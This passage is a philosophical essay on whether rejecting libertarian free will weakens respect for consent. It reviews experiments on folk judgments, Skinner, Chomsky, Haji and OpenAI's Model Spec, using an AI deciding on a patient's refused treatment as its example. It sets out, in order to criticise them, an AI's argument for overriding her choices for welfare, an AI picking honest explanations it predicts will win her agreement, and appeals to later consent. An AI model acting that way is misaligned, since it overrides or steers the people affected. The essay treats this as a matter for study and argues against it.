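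Nichols and Knobe suspected that people were reacting to the crime. They described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries for lunch. Universe B is the same except that nothing completely causes human decisions. More than 90 percent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

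The researchers then randomly gave the students different questions about Universe A. Some read about Bill, who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so he can be with his secretary, and 72 percent said he was fully morally responsible. Others read no story and were asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86 percent said no. The samples were small. For example, a shorter version of Bill's story produced an even split, but only 41 students took part in the comparison between that version and the general question.

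Nichols and Knobe compared two particular crimes in Universe A to test whether emotion explained the difference. Most students said that a man who stalks and rapes a stranger could be fully responsible, but that a man who cheats on his taxes could not.

One explanation is that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but anger stops them from applying it. Another is that people normally judge responsibility partly by feeling, and express the theory only when a researcher asks an abstract question. Nichols and Knobe think the first fits their results better, but they leave the matter open. If the first is right, many people would have to give up some of their judgments about desert to be consistent. If the second is right, a person could abandon the theory and go on blaming people much as before.

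Nahmias explains the incompatibilist answers differently. In *Determinism vs. Reductionism* (2006), he argued that most people are worried by certain reductionistic or mechanistic descriptions of human beings, such as the idea that a decision is nothing but chemistry, rather than by determinism. He later developed this into the claim that people confuse determinism with "bypassing", in which their beliefs and wishes have no effect on what they do. A student who makes this mistake might think that John would have ordered fries even if he had wanted a salad. Determinism doesn't imply this, because wanting fries is part of what causes John to order them.

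The description of Universe A may encourage the mistake, since students read in it that John's decision "had to happen". But Nichols and Knobe gave both groups the same description, so it alone can't explain why the groups answered differently. Nahmias could reply that Bill's story corrects the mistake by showing how his desires and plans led to what he did.

An experiment in *Forget the Folk* also gives reason to distrust the compatibilist answers. People read an argument for either determinism or indeterminism, and most said that whichever view they had read about was compatible with free will. Those who had read the case for determinism were also more likely to say that determinism in general is compatible with free will. Someone with a settled view on that question would have no reason to change it after reading that determinism is true. The paper suggests that many people start from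 the wish to keep moral responsibility and adjust their other views to fit.

### Results from twenty countries

The early experiments mostly used small groups of Americans. *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages each read one of two murder stories, assigned at random. In one, Bill kills his family in a deterministic universe. In the other, which closely resembles Frankfurt's story about Black and Jones, scientists have put a chip in Martin's brain and will make him kill his friend Adam if he decides not to. Martin decides on his own to kill Adam, and the scientists never interfere.

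The researchers got these results after excluding people who had misunderstood the stories. The figures for control, blame and punishment are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Martin, whom scientists would have stopped from choosing otherwise | Bill, in a deterministic universe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants included | 2,525 | 1,645 |
| Said he acted freely | 82% | 47% |
| Control over the killing | 5.0 | 3.3 |
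| Blame | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Deserved punishment | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Most people agreed with Frankfurt that Martin acted freely even though he had no alternative. They were much less sure about Bill, which suggests that the ultimate source of an action matters to many people. They still tended to blame Bill and think he deserved punishment, even though they thought he had little control. This doesn't show that they believed in basic desert, because the researchers didn't ask whether Bill should suffer even if punishing him would do no good.

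The difference between Bill and Martin also varied by region. It was clear in most of the American, European and Middle Eastern samples, but participants in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia gave the two men similar amounts of blame and punishment. (The stories also differ in length and motive, so the source of the action may not explain the whole difference.)

Nearly a third of those who read about Bill failed the comprehension question. They answered that earlier events had not brought about the murder, although they had just read that earlier events bring about everything. Hannikainen and colleagues think many people are so convinced that real choices are undetermined that they can't set this belief aside even for a story. That supports Caruso's view that ordinary people think of choice in libertarian terms. But believing that choices are undetermined is different from valuing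 them for that reason, and most of those who accepted that Bill's world was deterministic still blamed him.

### Changing belief and changing behaviour

In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler tested what else changes when people's belief in free will is weakened. In one experiment, some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, while others read a passage from the same book that didn't mention it. In a second experiment, participants thought about statements for or against free will. In both experiments, participants given the case against free will believed in free will less and cheated more on a test. Vohs and Schooler warned that deterministic messages might give people "the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes", which is close to what Smilansky fears.

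In 2014, Azim Shariff and colleagues reported that people who read material against free will, including articles about neuroscience, favoured less retributive punishment. Skeptics such as Pereboom and Caruso would expect and welcome this effect.

Other researchers then had trouble repeating the results. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* describes five attempts by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues to reproduce the work on cheating, each with between 162 and 982 participants. The attempts largely failed, and the researchers had difficulty even changing people's beliefs reliably. Another team, led by Andrew Monroe, found no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment.

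*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022), by Genschow, Cracco, Schooler and colleagues, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

| Effect of arguments against free will on | Experiments | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
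| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

The arguments do weaken belief in free will, but only slightly. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.29 means that about 61 percent of people exposed to the arguments believed in free will less strongly than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the arguments had no effect.

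The effect on antisocial behaviour looks similar in size, but it came mostly from small experiments, while the large ones tended to find nothing. This pattern often appears when researchers publish small studies only if the results are striking. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for such selective publication, the effect disappeared, as did the apparent effects on cheating and punishment, but the effect on belief in free will remained.

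These results don't prove that losing belief in free will has no consequences. The interval for cheating runs from a slight decrease to a large increase, and an analysis of 49 experiments on many kinds of behaviour and attitude found no clear evidence either way. But Genschow, Rigoni and Brass (2017) found in *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior* that people with weakened belief in free will were less inclined to explain other people's behaviour by their character, and another team replicated this in 2024.

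Genschow and colleagues found no larger effect on antisocial behaviour in the experiments that had clearly lowered belief, which suggests the behavioural effects aren't weak simply because the arguments hardly change anyone's mind. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* reports that Crick's passage lowered belief in free will about as much as it had in an earlier experiment but didn't affect how much people slowed down after making a mistake, although the earlier experiment had suggested it would.

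Even the change in belief may not last. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026) describes experiments in which a text against free will still seemed to affect people's answers a week later. The effect disappeared in a further experiment in which the researchers made sure that participants didn't connect the later questions with the text. Some people in the earlier experiments may have remembered the text and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

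A long-held belief might matter more than one acquired minutes ago. In *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment*, Martin, Rigoni and Vohs (2017) used World Values Survey data from 46 countries and found that people who believed more strongly in free will tended to support harsher punishment. But religion, politics or upbringing could influence both attitudes, so the survey can't show that giving up belief in free will would make anyone more lenient.

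### Consent and paternalism

Genschow and colleagues list 45 experiments on what happens when researchers weaken people's belief in free will. The experiments cover topics including cheating, prejudice, gratitude and learning, but only two are about autonomy or paternalism, and none is about consent.

Both of those experiments come from Hannikainen, Machery and Struchiner (2017), in *A deterministic worldview promotes approval of state paternalism*. Across five studies, the researchers found that a scientific, deterministic view of the world reduced opposition to paternalistic policies, regardless of people's politics. They suggest that scientific explanations of human behaviour make people doubt personal autonomy, and so weaken arguments that appeal to it.

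This is the most direct evidence that people link the two ideas, and it should worry anyone who expects respect for autonomy to survive the loss of libertarian freedom without effort. But it isn't clear what persuaded the participants. Some may have thought that determinism bypasses people's judgment, which is a mistake. Others may have concluded from the science that people make predictable errors, which is Sarah Conly's reason for paternalism and has nothing to do with libertarian freedom. Approving of a government policy is also very different from approving of an operation on a competent woman who has refused it. Other effects in this field have disappeared in larger samples, so these experiments need to be repeated.

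Studies of what people mean by freedom and consent are more reassuring. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and concluded that ordinary people, especially educated Americans, mainly think of free will as the ability to choose according to their own goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free of other constraints. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people also think free will requires a soul or the absence of determinism.

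This ordinary idea of free will is very close to the standard conditions for valid consent. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested people's views of consent in cases about sex, medicine and police searches. Participants were less likely to accept someone's consent as valid if that person lacked the capacity to make autonomous decisions. Having the capacity mattered more than using it well, so a capable person's irrational decision could still count as valid consent. That agrees with Lord Donaldson's view that a competent patient may refuse treatment for irrational reasons. However, participants weren't told that the decisions were determined, so the results don't show how people would judge consent if they accepted determinism.

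Economists have recently studied paternalism on a large scale, though without asking about free will. *VoxEU Column on Paternalistic Preferences*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes an experiment in which participants could intervene in other people's risky choices. Over 85 percent gave the other person information when they could, but only about a third were willing to remove the risky option. *Paternalism Across the World*, by Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, reports a survey of about 60,000 people in 58 countries. It also found that people prefer "soft" paternalism to "hard", though the strength of that preference varies greatly between places. (Economists call an intervention "soft" if it leaves people their options; Feinberg uses the word differently.) On this evidence, most people would want an AI to show Ruth its forecast, and many fewer would want it to take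 the decision away from her.

People also differ in how much they want to choose. *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the value of choosing from the value of getting a better result. Most participants valued having the choice for its own sake, but a significant minority preferred not to choose. An AI that respected autonomy could let such people hand decisions over to it, which is different from taking decisions away from someone like Ruth, who wants to make them.

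The lack of research on consent matters because we can't infer people's views on consent from experiments on blame. Blame often involves anger, and Nichols and Knobe's results suggest that anger affects what people say about determinism. A patient who turns down a treatment rarely makes anyone angry. People might therefore judge her case as they judged the tax cheat's and decide that determinism makes a difference, or they might think the causes of her decision are irrelevant because nobody wants to punish her.

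### What an AI could learn from the answers

An AI that learned people's values from their answers to the general question about Universe A would conclude that they don't think anyone is responsible in a deterministic world, but it would conclude the opposite from their answers to Bill's story. Averaging the answers wouldn't help, because the average would depend on how many questions of each kind researchers happened to ask.

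It might be better to ask what people think after reflection. Nichols and Knobe told 19 people about the conflict between the two sets of answers and asked which judgment they would keep. Ten decided that nobody in Universe A could be responsible, and nine still held Bill responsible. In the study of twenty countries, people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were less likely to say that Bill acted freely. But puzzle scores accounted for no more than about 3 percent of the variation in any of the four judgments, and being good at such puzzles doesn't mean that someone has thought about free will.

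Professional philosophers have thought about free will, and most of those who answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey were compatibilists about it in general. The more reflective members of the public lean slightly towards incompatibilism in Bill's case. An AI that tried to predict what everyone would endorse after enough thought would therefore have little basis for a confident answer about desert.

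The experiments also provide little evidence about agents who fully accept that there is no libertarian free will. Reading a few pages by Crick usually makes a participant only slightly less sure of free will. An AI might accept the premise completely and apply it to every decision, so the lack of a clear effect on people's behaviour is no evidence that the AI's behaviour would stay the same.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether people value libertarian freedom in consent. Researchers could describe a deterministic world to one group and an undetermined world to another, make clear that people's reasons still affect what they do in the deterministic world, and check that participants had understood. They could then ask both groups whether doctors may treat Ruth after her calm refusal, after her son's threat and during her delirium. If determinism made little difference to the answers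 but the threat and the delirium made a large one, that would be good evidence that libertarian freedom is not what people value in consent. Researchers should also ask some participants for a general rule, and let those whose answers conflict reconsider, because the work on blame shows that answers can depend heavily on the form of the question.

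## The argument from determinism to overriding people's choices

An AI that rejected libertarian free will might reason about patients like Ruth in this way:

1. A person's choice gives others a reason not to interfere only if it is free in the libertarian sense.
2. No choice is free in that sense.
3. So nobody's choice gives anyone a reason not to interfere.
4. If choices give no such reasons, only welfare matters.
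5. So the AI ought to override a choice whenever doing so would raise welfare.

Someone who gives up libertarian free will has to accept step 2, so step 3 depends entirely on step 1. But a patient's equal standing, her wish to run her own life and her need for protection from domination are all reasons not to override her choices, even if those choices have causes. If an AI believes step 1 only because it took the word "free" in its instructions to mean libertarian freedom, it has misread its instructions and learned nothing about what matters.

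Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Even if a refusal had no moral weight in itself, the AI might have promised Ruth that nobody would treat her without permission, and promises can matter apart from their effects on welfare. The AI would also be holding choice to a stricter standard than welfare. Many people believe they have a soul that enjoys or suffers whatever happens to them. An AI that concluded there are no souls would presumably keep caring about pain and drop only the mistaken belief. It would need to explain why it didn't do the same with refusals.

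Step 5 goes too far even for someone who cares only about welfare. If patients learned that a hospital might treat them by force, some would hide their symptoms or stay at home until it was too late. A policy of respecting refusals could then produce more good years than one of overriding unwise refusals, although Ruth might lose hers. But this reason would be weak if the AI could override people without anyone finding out.

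### Skinner and Chomsky

The psychologist B. F. Skinner reached a similar conclusion. He studied how the consequences of behaviour make it more or less likely to happen again, and called those that make it more likely reinforcers. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) argued that genes and environment control everything people do. He used the term "autonomous man" for the inner agent supposedly independent of these influences, which he thought was a fiction.

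If Skinner is right, declining to control people leaves them under the control of other influences, which may be worse. A teacher who only chooses what a student will read still exerts control, though it may be hard to detect. A child who no longer needs to be told when to leave for school has come under the control of the clock. Skinner concluded that people who defend freedom object only to control they can see, and so "block progress toward a more effective technology of behavior".

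This is partly true, because if the AI leaves Ruth alone, her choice will still depend on her past, her family and what her doctors happened to say. Rousseau thought children should depend on things rather than on people, and Skinner replied that depending on things isn't independence either. That is a good reply if independence means having no causes. But someone who fears domination wants independence from other people's power, and things such as clocks don't threaten that because they have no plans for anyone.

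Skinner opposed punishment and wanted to replace threats with rewards. He also saw that controllers might abuse their power. The B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes his view that the way to prevent this is to look at the conditions controllers work under, and he wanted controllers to belong to the group they controlled. An AI could not easily meet that requirement, because it would never be subject to the treatment it imposed on people.

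Chomsky (1971), in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, replied that Skinner had no evidence that the environment fully determines behaviour. He also thought Skinner's science implied nothing about whether control is desirable, and said it could be "as congenial to an anarchist as to a Nazi". If people by nature want to do work they have freely chosen, without technocrats interfering, a science of behaviour could show how to arrange society so that they can. An AI that knew exactly what influenced Ruth's decisions could likewise use that knowledge to shield her from her son's pressure.

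Chomsky observes that a prison guard can often predict what the prisoners will do, but he calls it "grotesque" to conclude that nobody need care about their freedom. He also distinguishes a person who gives in to a threat from one who "chooses" to obey Newton's laws while falling from a tower. That distinction remains even if both events are fully caused, because only the first person could have responded to a reason to act differently.

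He is less fair when he says that Skinner's scheme provides no objection to a concentration camp so frightening that nobody ever disobeys. Skinner wanted to reduce threats as well as punishments.

### If determinism removes every duty

The last step of the override argument contains the word "ought", and determinism may be a threat to that too. Haji (2021), in *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness*, argues as follows:

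1. If a person ought to do something, they can do it.
2. An act is wrong for a person exactly when they ought to refrain from it.
3. So an act is wrong only if the person can avoid it.
4. If determinism is true, nobody can avoid doing what they do.
5. So if determinism is true, nothing is wrong for anyone.
6. If nothing is wrong, nothing is obligatory, because failing to do something obligatory would be wrong.
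7. So if determinism is true, nobody has any obligations.

Haji thinks permission disappears as well. A permissible act is either obligatory or optional, and an act is optional only if refraining from it is also permissible. He holds that refraining can be permissible only for someone able to refrain. He calls acts that are not obligatory, permissible or wrong "amoral". He uses the argument against the quarantine model, which relies on claims about what the state may do to dangerous people.

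An AI that used determinism to cancel its duty to leave Ruth alone would therefore also cancel the conclusion it was trying to reach, that it ought to override her. (As Nelkin argued, the problem may remain even if determinism is false.)

There is a gap between steps 4 and 5. Suppose a waiter finds a wallet and returns it, and that determinism is true. He can return it, because he does. The principle that "ought" implies "can" therefore allows that he ought to return it and that keeping it would be wrong. Step 4 shows only that what people actually do isn't wrong. To show that the waiter has no duty to return the wallet, Haji needs the further principle that people ought to do something only if they are also able not to do it. According to *Obligation and Responsibility*, Pereboom's (2024) review of Haji's book of the same name, Haji defends this principle by symmetry, arguing that if a wrong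 act has to be avoidable, a required act should be too.

Nadine Elzein, who has debated this principle with Haji, rejects it. Most people could not bring themselves to maim a child for money, but they still have a duty not to. She thinks it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but reasonable to demand what someone was bound to do anyway. Rosell (2014), in a review of Nelkin's *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*, reports that Nelkin also finds no good counterpart of the principle for praiseworthy actions.

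Without the extra principle, Haji's argument shows only that nobody in a deterministic world ever violates a duty, which is still a strange result. In Elzein's example, Ada's uncle collapses on the day he plans to leave most of his money to his children instead of her. If Ada walks away without calling an ambulance, then on this argument she had no duty to call one. Elzein answers that this should make no difference to Ada while she is deciding. She doesn't know beforehand which option determinism has closed, and her uncle's life gives her the same reason to call whether or not she has a duty to.

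An AI deciding about Ruth would be in a similar position, since it would know in advance that nothing it did could violate a duty. That would be dangerous if it cared only about avoiding violations, but if it cared about what the duties protect, it would have the same reasons as before.

Nelkin also rejects step 4. On her account, as Garrett (2013) explains in another review of her book, a person is able to do something if they have the necessary capacities, skills and knowledge, and nothing interferes with their using them. By this standard, the café thief was able to leave the wallet alone because he knew how to and nobody was stopping him. Haji calls this a weak sense of "can". In the strong sense, a person can do otherwise only if they could do so given exactly the same past and laws of nature.

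Pereboom, although a skeptic about desert, gives an example that supports the weak sense. Mario speaks Italian and English, and orders in English from an Italian waiter. A friend says, "You could have ordered in Italian!" This seems true, even if the past and the laws of nature together settled that he would order in English.

Haji objects that a weak ability may be only a general one. Someone who has promised to collect a friend from the airport still knows how to drive when he is too drunk to do it, but he has no obligation to drive. Pereboom thinks compatibilists can answer this objection by requiring an ability that the person can use in the circumstances, as Mario can. If he is right, determinism doesn't remove people's duties, including any duty to respect Ruth's refusal.

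An AI might give up the word "ought" and say only that it would be better if Ruth had the treatment. Pereboom keeps an evaluative "ought" of roughly this kind. But if respecting refusals is also valuable, leaving her untreated would be better in one way, and the AI again has to compare two values. Haji's argument may go further. *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, Pereboom's review of an earlier book by Haji, discusses the claim that determinism also threatens objective practical reasons, which would include any reason to lengthen Ruth's life.

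This symmetry does little to protect Ruth. If an AI had no duties and no objective reasons, it would have no duty or objective reason to leave her alone, and it would do whatever its goals led it to do.

### A sum for Ruth's case

An AI will probably not be certain about any of this, so it might weigh the possibilities. Suppose that forcing the treatment on Ruth gains 10 units of value. If her refusal has whatever makes refusals matter, overriding it also loses 30 units. Let *p* be the probability that it does. The expected value of overriding her is 10 − 30*p*, compared with 0 for leaving her alone, so the AI should override her only if *p* is below one third.

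Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.1 chance that people have libertarian freedom after all, in which case her refusal matters. If they don't have it, the AI thinks there is a 0.7 chance that refusals matter anyway. Then:

*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73

Overriding her scores 10 − 30 × 0.73 = −11.9, so the AI should leave her alone. Different views about whether refusals matter without libertarian freedom give different results:

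| Probability that refusals matter without libertarian freedom | *p* | Score for overriding Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | −11.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | −3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | +1.6 |

Whether the AI believes in libertarian freedom hardly affects the answer. If it became certain that there is no such freedom, *p* would fall only from 0.73 to 0.70, and the score would rise from −11.9 to −11. To justify overriding Ruth, the AI would have to be fairly confident that nothing except libertarian freedom could make her refusal matter. With the other numbers unchanged, it would have to assign a probability below about 0.26 to something else making her refusal matter.

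The figures of 10 and 30 are invented, and nobody knows how to measure years of life and respect for a decision on one scale. If the 30 were 12, overriding her would score about +1.2, so an AI free to choose the numbers could justify almost anything. The benefit also depends on the forecast. If the treatment had a 0.8 chance of gaining her 10 and a 0.2 chance of leaving her worse off by 5, the expected gain would be 7, and overriding her would score −14.9 with the original 30.

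The sum also treats respect as a weight, so a large enough benefit would always outweigh it. If the treatment gained 25 units, then by this sum the AI should force it on her. Many people instead think of respect as a constraint, a limit on what one may do to someone even for a greater good. Jan Narveson, in *Comment on Levy's 'Forced to be free?'*, says that an outsider who disagrees with a person about that person's own good "has no authority to override" the person's preference. He stresses that this is a moral position, not a claim about who knows best. On his view, a better forecast or a larger benefit would not give the AI that authority.

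It isn't obvious how an AI should act if it is unsure whether such a constraint exists. It could treat any violation as infinitely bad, but then even a one-in-a-million chance of violating the constraint would forbid it to pull someone back from a collapsing bridge. It could instead treat a competent refusal as final whenever it thinks a constraint is reasonably likely, and weigh expected harms and benefits only where nobody has clearly refused. This rule also needs a cut-off for how likely the constraint must be, but the probability that one applies to Ruth's refusal would be well above any sensible cut-off.

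### Persuasion when every choice has causes

An AI that is not allowed to force Ruth might still try to change her mind. If she then agrees, its words will have helped cause her agreement, just as a drug in her tea would have. Skinner thought this showed that people draw the line between persuasion and control in the wrong place. He found it surprising that those who object to manipulating behaviour make "the most vigorous efforts to manipulate minds".

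In one of Skinner's examples, a child is using a knife dangerously. An adult can take the knife away or explain why one should never cut towards oneself. Skinner says the explanation works only because the child has already been trained to respond to instructions, so both methods control the child. In his view, people approve of persuasion because it is weak, which lets persuaders deny that they are controlling anyone.

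Chomsky answers that persuasion can be very effective. A doctor's argument that smoking will cause a horrible death may work better than any system of rewards. Chomsky also points out that an argument's force, at least for a rational person, depends on whether its conclusion follows. If persuasion worked merely by mentioning pleasant or unpleasant things, an argument would be just as persuasive with its steps in random order.

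One could adapt Fischer and Ravizza's test of reasons-responsiveness to tell whether an influence engages a person's reasoning or bypasses it. The test is whether the influence would still work if the reasons were worse. Suppose a doctor tells Ruth that one in fifty patients suffers constant pain from a treatment, and she agrees to have it. If she would have refused on hearing that the figure was one in two, the doctor's explanation engaged her reasoning. A drug that made her agree whatever the figure was would have bypassed it. The explanation and the drug can differ in this way even if both are fully deterministic.

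Researchers who study AI systems draw similar distinctions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it, whereas a manipulator may exploit biases or misrepresent the facts.

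However, not everything that people call manipulation involves bypassing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Irving, who can't persuade Tonya with reasons and tries other tactics, such as exaggerating the advantages of what he wants or making her feel guilty. He relies on Tonya to reason well from false information when he exaggerates, and he may be quite open about making her feel guilty. *Interpersonal Manipulation* concludes that counterexamples seriously undermine the theories that define manipulation as hidden influence, as subverting autonomy or as bypassing rationality. The AI could therefore pass the test and still have treated Ruth improperly.

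A very good predictor makes this problem worse. Suppose there are twenty honest ways to explain the treatment, which differ in order, emphasis and examples. The AI predicts that Ruth would refuse after twelve of them and agree after eight, so it picks one of those eight. Everything it tells her is true, she thinks carefully about it, and she would have reacted differently to worse evidence. But her agreement was certain before she heard the explanation, because the AI had chosen one that would produce it. If it had picked at random, she would have had a 40 percent chance of agreeing.

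Every explanation has some order and emphasis, and the AI can predict the effect of each, so it can't solve this by looking for a neutral one. But it can answer the questions Ruth asks and include what patients in her position usually want to know, rather than choosing its words for their effect on her decision. Most importantly, it should explain the treatment in the same way as it would have if it had predicted that she would refuse. Ruth can't check this herself, so it would help if someone could inspect how the AI chose its explanation, or if an adviser who favoured refusal could also talk to her.

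If Ruth would agree whichever of the twenty explanations she heard, the AI's prediction gives it no extra power over the outcome. If her answer would change with small differences in wording, she may not have a settled view yet. The AI could tell her that and give her more time.

### Consent that the AI produced

Suppose the AI uses one of the eight explanations and Ruth signs the form. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, says that brainwashing can't produce valid consent because it bypasses a person's rational processes. The AI didn't bypass Ruth's, so her consent seems valid by that standard. But Chwang leaves open which causal histories are acceptable, and this one is suspicious because, if the first explanation had failed, the AI might have kept trying others until she signed. It would then have left her no real chance to refuse, like Black in Frankfurt's example.

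An AI that corrects a patient's mistake about pain helps to cause her consent. Unlike an AI set on getting her consent, it would have accepted a refusal once she knew the facts. People can rely on consent they helped to bring about if they left the decision to the person consenting, as surgeons do when they explain an operation and let the patient decide.

A surgeon who knows nothing about the AI's selection isn't to blame for operating, because he has a signed form from a competent, well-informed woman. But the AI can't use her signature to justify what it did, any more than a gunman can justify keeping a car by showing that the owner signed it over.

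Gradual influence is harder to judge. When a person has been brainwashed, Chwang thinks their earlier opinion should count for more. But the children of cult members may never have had another opinion. Someone who had talked to the same AI since childhood might also have no earlier view for others to respect, so they would have to ask how the AI had influenced her and whether she had been able to hear and consider objections.

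### Consent that comes afterwards

The AI might also treat Ruth because it predicts that she will approve once she has enjoyed a few of her ten good years. Gerald Dworkin suggested something similar about parents, who in effect bet that their children will later recognize that their restrictions were wise. Most philosophers have since rejected the idea that later consent can make an earlier act permissible. Chwang defends the idea by arguing that most objections apply equally to consent given in advance.

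Chwang begins by distinguishing consent from gratitude. In one example, a gang knocks a man out, so he misses a plane that later explodes. The man may be very glad, but he can still think the gang wronged him and demand compensation. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means no longer minding what the other person did and giving up the right to complain or seek compensation. Predicting that Ruth will be glad to be alive is therefore different from predicting that she will consent.

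One objection is that she might die before she can give this consent, so whether it was permissible to treat her would depend on luck. Chwang answers that luck can affect prior consent too, as when someone tricks a surgeon into thinking that a patient has agreed. If we judge the surgeon by what he reasonably expected, we should judge someone who relied on later consent the same way.

That may be fair, but it gives an AI that predicts people accurately a great deal of power. If a reasonable expectation of later consent is enough, the AI is allowed to override any refusal when it expects people to stop minding that it did. It might also be able to influence whether they stop. Chwang tentatively compares later consent to forgiveness. If that comparison is right, Ruth's later consent would not show that the AI had done nothing wrong, because people forgive wrongs.

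Chwang considers a man who has sex with women who refuse, because he expects them not to mind later. He grants for the sake of argument that this is wrong, and explains why by saying that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent at any other time. But it is hard to see why such a rule should cover sex and not surgery, since both involve access to a person's body. Later consent is more plausible as a justification in the emergencies he also considers, such as pulling someone off an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them, but Ruth's doctors have had time to warn her and she has answered.

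Later approval may also depend on what the AI does. Suppose that if the AI treats Ruth, she will come to feel that it was right to do so, and that if it doesn't, she will spend her last months at home and feel just as sincerely that it was right to listen to her. Each forecast supports the choice that would make it come true, so neither gives the AI a reason to prefer treating her. Her current opinion, that she doesn't want treatment, is the only one that doesn't depend on what the AI decides.

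## What AI developers and AI models say about human choice

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its GPT models should treat people's choices. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

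People can do all of these things even if their choices have causes. An AI can help a patient understand her options, or make it easier for her to act on her decision, without any view about libertarian freedom. A model that learned the value in these terms would not have to give up any part of it if it came to believe that libertarian freedom does not exist.

### Predictions and decisions

OpenAI ranks the instructions in its Model Spec by who may change them. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞 comparing the new version with the previous one, explains that nothing in a conversation can override the highest level, while the lowest consists of defaults that don't apply when the context makes clear that the user wants something else. OpenAI tries to put as many rules as possible at the lowest level, so that users have wide discretion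 and the model doesn't overprotect them.

The part of the document closest to Ruth's case concerns people who may regret what they ask for. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally, because people need its help most in situations they failed to foresee. But OpenAI also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention possible consequences and help the user reconsider. But it may not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

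That rule excludes two of the excuses an AI might give for treating Ruth: that she would agree if she were rational, and that she will approve later. The rule applies just as strongly when forecasts improve, because a model that predicts with 99 percent confidence that the user will regret the email still has only a forecast.

日本時事新聞 describes an example in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake to place the order without comment, because that ignores the earlier request, or to refuse outright, because that gives the earlier request too much weight. The model should ask whether the user intends an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

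This advice is sensible for the cake example, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. A harder case would be a user who asks the model in January to keep them away from gambling sites, then insists at two in the morning in June that tonight is an intended exception. Asking the user won't help, because they have already answered. The model has to work out which of the user's two decisions has authority over the other. Joel Feinberg's list of things that make a choice less voluntary, such as a disturbed emotional state, would help somewhat, but a theory about whether either decision had causes wouldn't.

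OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that its models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". That standard is stricter than a ban on lies. If eight of twenty honest explanations would make Ruth agree, an AI that picked one of those eight to get her agreement would be steering her without telling her anything false. The 2026 version keeps a related default. Users may ask the model to argue for a particular view, but as Newsroom America reports, the model shouldn't assume they want this just from what it thinks they would like to hear.

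A model that remembers past conversations also has to distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. This matters for consent because a patient who has complained about hospitals or sounded hopeful in ten conversations still hasn't refused or agreed to anything.

### Why OpenAI wants obedience, and whom it protects

OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It says it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom", and that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

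This is partly an argument about domination, since hundreds of millions of people would depend on one company's moral opinions, even if those opinions were good and the company rarely acted on them. It also obstructs the last step of the argument from determinism to overriding people's choices, because a model might become convinced that only welfare matters and still have no instruction to increase it.

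However, doing what users ask is different from respecting everyone's choices, and Ruth may not be the user. If her hospital runs the model and tells it to get more patients to accept treatment, faithfulness to the hospital's intent doesn't protect her, so she has to rely on other parts of the document. Under the value of care, the model should consider the people its work affects and follow professional norms, which for doctors include getting consent. The model also needs explicit permission before its actions affect other people in ways that go beyond social norms, and the hospital shouldn't be able to give that permission on Ruth's behalf. But in the October revision OpenAI moved this rule on side effects from the highest level to one that users can override, which Mowshowitz regrets. The firm limits remain, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already described human safety and human rights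 as "paramount" to the company's mission.

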